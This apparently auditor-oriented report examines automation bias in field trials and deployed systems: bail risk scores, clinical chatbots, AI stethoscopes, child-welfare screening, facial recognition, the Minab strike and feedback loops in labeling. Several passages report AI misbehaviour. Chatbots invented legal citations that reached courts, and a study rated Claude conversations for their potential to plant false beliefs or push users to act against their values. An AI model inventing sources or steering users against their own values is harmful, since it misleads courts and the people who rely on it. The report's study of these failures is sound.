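Suppose each half had 1,000 people. Without the PSA, the judge gives 750 people signature bonds, and the police rearrest 180 of them. With it, the judge gives 740 people signature bonds, and the police rearrest 175. Errors of the first kind fall by five. But the number of harmless people with signature bonds also falls, from 570 to 565, so five more people face needless bail and the total number of errors is unchanged. The method doesn't require knowing how many of the people given bail were harmless. It gives the difference between the two groups' error rates, but not the error rate of either group.

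Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder, because the PSA was never used alone to decide a case. In the half of the trial without the PSA, the judge set bail for 89 people for whom the PSA would have recommended signature bonds. The judge was right about all 89 if they all would have committed new crimes, and the PSA's recommendation was right for all 89 if none would have. The researchers report the range between these extremes, which they can narrow using the other half of the trial, where the judge set bail for only 70 such people.

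The judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and the researchers know what those people did next. The PSA alone would have set needless bail for those who stayed out of trouble, and it could have spared at most 89 others. About three-quarters of the people in the trial were not arrested for a new crime, so even a range is enough to show that the PSA would almost certainly have set more needless bail than the judge did.

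### What the PSA changed

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the PSA to the judge did not reliably change the judge's overall error rate or either kind of error. The PSA alone would have been harsher than the judge, with substantially more needless bail. Its overall error rate was also reliably higher than the judge's for non-white arrestees. The judge alone was the better choice if one needless bail does at least 1.78 times as much harm as one signature bond followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. An older language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information as the PSA, though unlike the judge, it had not heard the lawyers.

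Griffin and colleagues' final report covers the whole trial. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 percent received signature bonds when the judge had the PSA and 58 percent when the judge did not. Yet 28 percent of people in the PSA group and 27 percent in the other group were arrested for a new crime, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates and days in jail also did not differ reliably between the groups.

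The report offers two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If so, even a perfect risk score could have prevented little crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their definition of a correct decision. Bail counts as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would commit the same crime after paying bail.

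The method has two other weak points. It assumes that the PSA affects defendants' later conduct only through the judge's decision, but defendants sometimes heard about the PSA. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing in which the official called the case "a close call" and told the defendant that the decision would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". A remark like that probably changes few people's behavior. Judges may also have learned from the PSA and applied its logic in hearings without it, which would make its measured effect too small. The researchers analyzed only first arrests partly to reduce this risk.

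### A test for copying in specialist clinics

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that checked doctors' notes for automation bias. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and caregivers and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before the consultation, two-thirds of the patients spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot called PreA, which wrote a report suggesting diagnoses and tests. The specialist read the report for about 15 seconds. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA by themselves and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it.

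The classifier test mentioned earlier used 576 notes written with PreA's help and 300 written without it, with a third of the notes held back for testing. The classifier scored 0.57 on F1, which combines precision (how many of the notes it labeled as assisted really were) with recall (how many of the assisted notes it found). Labeling this mix of notes by coin toss would also score about 0.57. The researchers overstate this result when they call it "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

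One reason is that the researchers let doctors see the report only on the patient's phone, to stop them from pasting it into their notes. A hospital that put the report inside its record system, beside an empty text box, might get a very different result. Doctors also left roughly 24 to 31 percent of entries blank, depending on the part of the note, and it is impossible to tell from a blank entry whether the doctor relied on the chatbot.

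The classifier could also miss a small number of serious errors. If doctors adopted a wrong diagnosis from PreA in one case in fifty, the notes as a whole would look much the same. The researchers compared the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments in each group, but replacing a right diagnosis with a wrong one would not change the count. They had no independent correct diagnoses against which to check the notes or the counts.

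Where doctors did write something, it agreed with PreA's report at least 92 percent of the time. This could mean PreA was usually right, doctors deferred to it, or both. The Dane County researchers could check how often judges' decisions matched recommendations they hadn't seen, but the PreA researchers had no similar comparison because patients in the comparison group never used the chatbot. The PreA researchers could have had every patient use it and withheld half of the reports from the doctors, as Cusacovich and colleagues did in their simulated consultations.

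Doctors probably used the reports in their reasoning. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said PreA was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 listed its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features.

### Stethoscopes that stayed in the drawer

An AI stethoscope records the heart's sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds and reports any signs of three heart conditions. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomized 205 British general practices, of which 96 received the device and training and 109 continued as usual. Over the following year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the device brought no detectable benefit.

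The main reason was probably that doctors seldom used it. They recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, or fewer than two for every 100 patients. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, after 12 months 70 percent of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently. Pillay's commentary on the trial, *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, reports that nearly 40 percent had stopped altogether and that five practices made 34 percent of all recordings.

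This is disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. They blamed disuse on false alarms, and the device produced many of them. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it. But in explaining the disuse, the researchers stress that the device added steps to the appointment and worked poorly with the practices' record systems, so staff had to enter results by hand.

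An audit of accuracy would miss this problem because it would examine only the recordings that doctors made. Relative AI reliance would miss it too, because it can be measured only when the doctor has a recommendation to accept or reject. To detect disuse, an auditor must also count the patients on whom doctors could have used the device but did not. Patients who came in with breathlessness or swollen legs would be a better group for this than all registered patients, most of whom have no reason to have their hearts examined.

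Patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis as similar patients in the other practices. Newspapers reported this comparison in 2025, before the full results appeared. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the comparison is no longer randomized evidence. The trial assigned the device to practices at random, but doctors chose which patients to examine with it and may well have picked those they already suspected of having heart disease. The researchers matched examined patients with similar ones elsewhere, but could obtain the necessary records for only about half of them.

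The two results do not necessarily conflict. If the examined patients had an average risk of heart failure, more than doubling their diagnoses would have raised the practices' total by only about 2.4 percent, too little for this trial to detect. The trial therefore shows that handing out the stethoscopes achieved little, but it cannot establish how well they work when doctors use them.

### Reviewing default judgments

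A court can issue a default judgment against someone who never responds to a lawsuit. Only 6 percent of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond, so the court's own check may be their main protection. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented it.

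The researchers then built an assistant that checks each case against seven legal requirements and cites the passages it relied on. In a simulation, 66 law students reviewed real case files, half of them with the assistant. The researchers did not plant the assistant's errors. On average, students with the assistant judged each requirement about 26 percent faster, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher.

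The researchers estimated over-reliance by comparing how often assisted and unassisted students got a requirement right when the assistant's recommendation was wrong. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 20 requirements. If unassisted students get 15 of them right and assisted students get 12 right, the assistant's estimated effect is a net loss of three correct answers. Like the earlier comparison with a separate group of unaided officers, this method doesn't require students to answer before seeing the recommendation, but it gives only a net figure. Some of the gap may reflect ordinary differences between students.

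When the assistant was wrong, assisted students caught most of its errors but still tended to answer correctly somewhat less often than unassisted students. The gains from its correct advice were larger than this loss. The estimated loss is based on few errors, because the assistant's accuracy ranged from 87 to 98 percent across the seven requirements. With 204 reviews in each group, it gave about 27 wrong recommendations on the requirement it found hardest and about four on the easiest.

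The students worked under different conditions from court staff. They had up to ten minutes per case, while the researchers estimate that staff spend about four. They also used an explicit checklist, which is not standard practice at the court, and their decisions affected no one. Even the unassisted students were stricter than the court, which had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The assistant might therefore help staff more than it helped the students. But staff with four minutes per case may also skip the cited passages and accept the recommendation, and the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* moved closer to the AI's estimates when they had to hurry. The students used the assistant for a single session, so the experiment cannot measure how reliance changes over months. The researchers are planning a year-long study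 with the court.

### Why field results differ from laboratory results

Laboratory experiments often measure what happens when the AI is wrong, while a field trial usually averages over all cases. In the earlier mammogram example, rare wrong advice lowered overall accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. A trial would need about 10,000 cases in each group to reliably detect a fall of that size, say from 90 to 88.8 percent. A field trial may therefore find no overall effect even if automation bias is severe in the few cases where the AI fails.

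People at work also have other sources of information. The Dane County judge heard arguments from both lawyers, while a volunteer in an experiment often has little information besides what the AI provides. Showing the judge the PSA reduced disagreement with it from 30.1 to 24.5 percent of cases, a net reduction of less than one fifth, whereas the benefits officer in the earlier example gave way in two out of three disagreements.

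How the advice reaches people also matters. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a trial, with 120 primary care teams, of an AI that checks electrocardiograms for a weak heartbeat. Doctors diagnosed the condition in 2.1 percent of patients with the AI and 1.6 percent without it. Pillay points out that the AI's results appeared in the electrocardiogram report and triggered an automatic alert, so nearly everyone used it. Laboratory experiments usually put the advice on the screen too, so an organization can learn little from them about whether staff would go and look for it.

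Experience could make field results better than laboratory ones. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that teams in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis may have performed poorly on average partly because many experiments give people little practice with the AI and little feedback. Judges who set bail get that practice, but they also get little feedback.

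Employers can also end the comparison before they know the results. Clark-Bernhardt's county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019) announced that Dane County would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The final report appeared four years later. By then the county no longer had a randomly chosen group of hearings without the PSA, so it could only use its ordinary records to study any later change in how judges used the scores.

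## Records from deployed systems and investigations of failures

After its trial ended, Dane County had the same kind of evidence as most organizations, a record of what the system recommended and what people decided. Such records cover real decisions, often many more than an experiment could. But they rarely include the right answers or a comparison group that worked without the advice.

### Override logs

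An office that logs overrides, meaning decisions that depart from the AI's recommendation, can calculate how often staff accept the advice. A high acceptance rate may mean that the advice is good or that staff approve it without checking it.

Two offices can accept a model's recommendations at the same rate and still make very different numbers of wrong decisions. Suppose two benefits offices each log 1,000 recommendations, 60 of them wrong, and staff in each office accept 950 (95 percent) and override 50. In the first office, 45 of the overrides correct an error and 5 replace a right answer with a wrong one, leaving 20 wrong decisions. In the second, only 5 overrides correct an error and 45 create one, leaving 100 wrong decisions, 40 more than if staff had accepted every recommendation.

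To tell the offices apart, an auditor can have someone decide a sample of the claims again without seeing the score or the original decision. Reviewing the 50 overrides would quickly show the difference, because 45 were right in one office and 5 in the other. The accepted claims take more work. About 1.6 percent of them are wrong in the first office and 5.8 percent in the second, so the auditor would need around 300 from each to detect the difference reliably. They are still worth sampling, because an officer who correctly overrides two recommendations a year would have a perfect override record even if they never opened another file.

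Timing data can also help show whether an officer read the file. An officer who accepted a recommendation four seconds after opening a 20-page file did not read it, but a long interval may only mean that the officer was doing something else. An office can also hide the recommendation on a random share of claims, as the Dane County trial did, to learn how often staff would have agreed with it anyway.

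The log also has to keep each recommendation as it appeared on screen. If an office recalculates old scores with corrected data and discards the originals, it loses evidence of any wrong scores its staff saw.

### A software fault in Allegheny County

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses both the original and the corrected scores from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at the hotline take reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. It uses county records to predict whether each child will be placed outside the home or reported again, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. If a child scores 18 or more for placement, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in",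 but the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

For a time, a software fault made some database queries wrongly return zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. The researchers could therefore check whether workers noticed the errors, without planting any in real child-abuse reports. They analyzed 11,802 referrals in which the tool produced a score and the worker had a choice.

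The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of referrals both before and after it was introduced, probably because the agency investigates as many families as its resources allow, but they chose different families. They investigated 71 percent of the families whose correct score would have given them the mandatory label, up from 58 percent before the tool.

When the screen showed the label, workers investigated 66 percent of the time. They investigated less often when the label appeared only because of the fault, but still did so 57 percent of the time. Some of those investigations may have been sensible, since a family with a correct score of 17 could also have needed one. The researchers could not work out which families would have received a false label before the tool was introduced, so the study has no rate for workers without the tool to compare with the 57 percent.

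Workers did better when the score was too low than when it was too high. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated whatever score workers saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Skitka's students, by contrast, often missed events that their aid failed to announce. When the score was too high, workers investigated noticeably less often only in the highest score range.

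The workers had information that the faulty score lacked, because they had heard the call and could see the correct history in the county's records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The fault may have been unusually easy to notice, since a false zero matters most for a family with a long history that a worker can read. The comparison also relies on the score the model should have produced, which is not ground truth. Investigators' decisions do give some support to the workers' judgment. In the group with scores from 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, and for 15 percent of the others.

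### Overrides and racial gaps

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues compared the hotline's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The county then sent them better data, and they published the new results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The last row of this table uses their counts of children with the mandatory label.

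| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating every high-risk score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only the mandatory label | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The researchers conclude that workers reduced the tool's racial disparity by 10.8 points, from 17.9 to 7.1. Their version of the tool would lead to investigations of 58 percent of all children, more than the workers investigated, which could explain part of its larger gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the stricter rule in the last row would lead to investigations of only 26 percent of children and still produce a gap of 11.7 points.

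The tool never made these decisions alone, however, and the actual gap was almost the same before and after its introduction. Reporting only that workers had cut the disparity by 10.8 points could therefore give the false impression that the hotline had become much fairer. A later field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025), found that access to a tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, so the effect of a score may differ between agencies.

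The new data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. In the new one, the tool was correct for 48.4 percent and the workers for 50.4 percent. The county had corrected errors in the children's identification numbers and changed the rule for excluding families with open cases, which cut the number of children in the analysis from 51,750 to 35,697. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. They also doubt the measure, because it scored workers on outcomes that the tool predicts but the workers were not trying to predict. An auditor who takes over a prepared dataset should find out which cases it excludes.

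### Conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot's logs contain its advice and the user's reply, but usually not the decision that followed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. This is broader than automation bias, which overlaps most with the last kind. In those conversations, people asked what to do and appeared to follow the answer, for example by sending a partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it.

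To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. One version of Claude removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A stronger version rated each kind of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Claude then summarized common patterns.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about one conversation in 1,300 received a severe rating for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for moral judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild ratings were much more common, occurring in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

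These rates depend on the model's ratings. The researchers report that more than 95 percent of those ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases, which matter most here.

The researchers also looked for signs that people had acted on Claude's responses. Some users wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had written, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs of actions that went against a user's values appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent, or about 720. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret a decision never come back to tell the chatbot. But rating errors could make the figures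 too high. If the rating model wrongly found signs of actions against a user's values in one conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for 150 of the 270.

The main limit is that the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. They could not tell whether a user who wrote "perfect, I'll send this" later deleted the draft, or whether one who said nothing sent it. They also could not tell what users would have done without Claude. Users' ratings don't supply this information. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied.

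An employer could do better with its own chatbot. If a benefits officer asks whether a claim looks fraudulent, the office can store the claim number with the conversation and later compare the chatbot's advice with the decision. Outside researchers can seldom even link a conversation to a case. In a post on independent research, Anthropic acknowledges that these researchers must choose between analyses published by AI companies and public datasets that may not represent ordinary use. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage data.

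### Invented citations in court

When lawyers rely on AI, the results appear in public court filings, which their opponents have every reason to check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court imposed a $5,000 penalty after lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected such decisions from around the world in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

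Most of the people who file them are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in the database on October 12, including 885 from people representing themselves and 587 from lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate British collection, classifies 64 percent of its entries as involving people without lawyers and 18 percent as involving people with them. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors, because nobody knows how many people in each group use AI.

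Lawyers and people without one may also fail to catch invented cases for different reasons. A lawyer can look up a case in a commercial database in a minute or two, so failing to do so looks like automation bias, or just haste. Someone without a lawyer may have no access to such a database and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. The collections can't establish why the person in a given entry didn't check, and both include cases where a court only suspected AI use. In the US entries involving lawyers, the field for the AI tool usually contains "Implied" or "Unidentified".

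The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and Charlotin mainly credits better AI models. Part of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. The database has grown by 1,622 since then, but the quarterly figures for 2026 total only 1,390. If those figures cover the whole database, more than 200 of the additions must be older cases that Charlotin found late, and the counts for the most recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

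Better models had not solved the problem of false citations by the end of 2025. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default models in ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early models invented or garbled around 25 percent of them. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but was back up to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1. The experiment included no models released in 2026, so it does not contradict Charlotin's explanation of this year's decline.

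To judge how often people miss invented citations, an auditor would need to know how many AI-written drafts contained one and how many of those reached a court. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates a rate of one in 41,000 by dividing about 40 million US cases since January 2023 by the 955 or so that Charlotin had found in the country at the time. Clio, which sells software to law firms, points out that the count includes only errors that somebody caught. Most of the 40 million cases also probably involved no AI-written filing, so the rate makes the failure look much rarer than it is among people who use AI.

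At GPT-5.1's error rate of 6.57 percent per citation, about half of all drafts with ten citations would contain at least one bad citation. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster and Liu and colleagues modeled their tasks on filings that had already gone wrong. But if even a small fraction of US filings began as such drafts, either people correct most of the errors before filing or the courts miss a great many, and the database cannot show which.

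Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, and GPT-5 with search tools found 84 percent of the faulty citations. Its F1 score of 55 percent implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That share would be even higher in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors.

### Arrests after a facial-recognition match

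Some failures begin when people use a sound output for the wrong purpose. Police facial-recognition software compares an image, often a frame from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the faces that look most similar. It will usually return somebody even if the person in the image is not in the database. Police guidance therefore often requires officers to treat a match as a lead and confirm it with other evidence before they arrest anyone.

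In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry frame from the shop's video with an old driver's license photograph of him. The match report carried a warning that it was not grounds for arrest. A detective then showed a lineup that included Williams's photograph to a security contractor, who had seen the thief only in the same video. The contractor picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

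The police had formally followed the rule, since a person had confirmed the match. But the software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor was then asked who resembled that man, so the second check was likely to repeat the first one's mistake. An audit that recorded only whether a human had confirmed each match would have passed this case. A better test would be whether the confirming evidence could have cleared Williams, as phone records or a witness who had seen the thief might have done.

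Known cases like this come mostly from people who could prove that police had the wrong person and who found out that software was involved, so they cannot show how often it happens. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. The police also agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Such an audit can produce a rate because it includes the cases that nobody complained about.

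### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an airstrike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed at least 123 children, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's reporting. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in total, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps staff select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

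The most detailed account of the causes comes from US officials who spoke to the press in September. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of that coverage, says Pentagon investigators blamed poor intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. Years earlier, US intelligence had listed the school site as a military facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

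If that account is right, the staff made an omission error, because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current. Palantir replied in the same report that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Both statements could be true, since staff may have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir never meant it to perform, much as the Detroit detective relied on the software for an identification. An auditor could look for this mismatch before any failure by asking both the staff and the vendor which errors they expect the system to catch.

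Maven was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision. That would not rule out automation bias, because it affects decisions made by people.

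The Pentagon had not released the results of its investigation into the Iran school strike by November 26, according to Newsweek. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the investigation began in March and included interviews with service members who took part in the strike. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target, but without the findings it isn't clear what Maven displayed, whether Claude contributed to it, or how long anyone spent checking the site.

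It is also uncertain whether the strike would have happened without AI. The school was listed as a military site in a database that human planners would have used too. In 1999, with no AI involved, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners misidentified the building and their databases didn't show the embassy's correct location. Maven may have made such an error more likely in Minab by speeding up the work or by giving staff false confidence that something was checking the data. To find out, investigators would have to compare how carefully staff checked targets with and without the system, and count how many outdated records staff caught among the other targets.

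### Faults as evidence

An investigation can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, which is reason enough for other organizations to look for the same weakness. Auditors cannot use investigations to determine how often the failure happens, because errors that people catch in time are rarely investigated. Even a complete account of one failure may not show whether the AI caused it, since the same people might have made the same decision without the AI.

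The Allegheny fault brought researchers closer to answering both questions because the county had logged every referral, including those with correct scores and those where workers ignored a wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such faults are not uncommon but organizations rarely disclose them. An organization that finds one can save a copy of what its staff saw before correcting the scores, and so learn how they respond to wrong advice in real work without planting errors deliberately.

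## How feedback loops distort the data an audit uses

If a benefits office has used a fraud score for several years, its officers may have made no recent decisions without it. The office's records of fraud come from officers who saw the score and from investigations that the score prompted. An auditor who checks the scoring model against those records is partly comparing the model with its own past output. This is one result of a feedback loop, in which decisions made with AI change later data, models or people, and so change later decisions.

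### Reviewed decisions become labels

Suppose a model classifies 100 claims and gets 80 right. Officers review its answers, fix 10 of its 20 errors and never overturn a right answer. The office stores the reviewed answers as labels, which it will use to train and test models. These labels match the model's output on the 80 claims it got right and the 10 errors that nobody fixed, so the model appears 90 percent accurate. If the officers fix only 5 errors, it appears 95 percent accurate, and if they approve everything, it appears perfect. Its true accuracy is 80 percent in every case. The office is measuring the agreement rate rather than accuracy, so more automation bias among the officers makes the model look better.

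*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this inflation in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers assigned themes to 200 quotations from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labeled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone, but the same output scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

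These themes are matters of judgment, and the suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked, so some of the increase could reflect better labels. But an office with only the assisted labels could not tell how much. Confidence and agreement, the usual signs of quality, would not help either. People who saw suggestions felt more confident, and when the screen highlighted GPT-4's suggestions in advance, the share of suggestions that all five people chose rose from 8 to 38 percent. The assisted labels also changed what the conversations seemed to show. The theme "basing decisions on data" applied to 4 quotations in the unaided labels and 19 in the assisted ones.

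*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers an AI's suggested labels while they build the reference set. To reduce automation bias, it makes them select a label from a list instead of approving or rejecting the suggestion. This may not be enough, because the people whose labels produced GPT-4's score of 0.79 also had to select every label themselves.

Hiding the AI's label from the human labeler is safer than showing it. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a working system in which a person and an AI label each sampled conversation separately. When they disagree, another reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the AI's reasoning. When they agree, their label becomes final, so a mistake that both make can still enter the reference set.

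Reviewers may also check less where a model reports low uncertainty. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), people corrected boxes that a model had drawn on images. Those who could see the model's uncertainty edited the low-uncertainty boxes less often than those who could not. This is sensible if the uncertainty estimates are good, but if they are poor, as they may be early in training, the mistakes with the lowest estimated uncertainty will pass into the next training set.

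### What happens after several rounds of retraining

Retraining on reviewed labels can make a model better or worse. Suppose two offices start with the same model, which is right on 80 of 100 claims, and officers in both offices wrongly change one in ten of its right answers. Officers in the careful office correct half of its errors, while those in the hurried office correct a quarter. If each new model is exactly as accurate as the labels from the previous round, the first retraining raises accuracy to 82 of 100 claims in the careful office and lowers it to 77 in the hurried one.

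| | Careful office | Hurried office |
|---|---|---|
| First model, true accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| First model, accuracy against reviewed labels | 82% | 87% |
| Second model, true accuracy | 82% | 77% |
| True accuracy after many rounds | 83% | 71% |
| Accuracy against reviewed labels after many rounds | 83% | 86% |

An auditor with only the reviewed labels would prefer the hurried office's model at every stage, although it is getting worse.

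*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) gives a general account of this process. It compares the quality of a model with the quality of the decisions people make when using it. Retraining on those decisions improves the model if they are better than the model's own output, and degrades it if they are worse. Quality can stabilise once the team does no better or worse than the model, possibly well below the best achievable level. Sühr and colleagues note that a company that never measures ground truth cannot tell whether its models are steadily improving or getting worse.

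In one experiment, 1,408 participants had to choose the most valuable combination of 18 items within a weight limit. Some had advice from one of six models, whose solutions averaged between 72 and 92 percent of the best possible value. Participants with the weakest model achieved 89.4 percent and those with the strongest 92.6 percent. People outperformed the weaker models but did not reliably outperform the strongest, so the researchers estimate that performance would settle at around 92 percent after repeated retraining.

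That result is encouraging, but the researchers did not run successive rounds of retraining, and they trained the six models on optimal solutions instead of participants' answers. The screen also showed participants the value of their own solution and the model's, so they could see which was better, yet some still submitted the worse one. A benefits officer has no such display and could easily do worse than these participants at improving on a weak model.

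### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even a careful reviewer cannot label an outcome that nobody observed. This selective labels problem, seen in the Dane County trial, also arises in hiring, because an employer learns how well applicants do the job only if it hires them.

In the benefits office described at the start, the model flagged 116 of 1,000 claims, including 18 of the 20 frauds. Suppose the office investigates every flagged claim and no others. Its records will contain 18 frauds, all of which the model flagged, so the model will appear to catch 100 percent of fraud when it actually catches 90 percent. If a new type of fraud never triggers a flag, the office will never investigate it, and the next model will have no examples of it to learn from.

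Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show how such a gap can grow over time. They model a police force with one officer and two areas, A and B, as an urn of colored balls:

1. The urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. The proportions represent the force's current estimate of where crime happens.
2. Each day, the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back.
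3. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same color. It learns nothing about the area the officer did not visit.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the proportions of the two colors settle at a random value that depends on how many balls of each color the urn held at the start. They do not reliably approach half and half, so the force never learns that the areas are alike.

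Suppose a visit uncovers crime 10 percent of the time in area A and 11 percent in area B. Area B should receive about 52 percent of patrols, but the model eventually sends the officer there every time. The model picks each patrol area by drawing a ball from an urn, red for A and black for B, and adds another ball of that color if the officer finds crime. When the urn has equal numbers of each color, it gains an average of 11 black balls for every 10 red ones. This raises area B's share of patrols, so an even larger share of recorded crime comes from there. The expected ratio of new black balls to new red ones is always 1.1 times the ratio already in the urn, so area B's share keeps growing.

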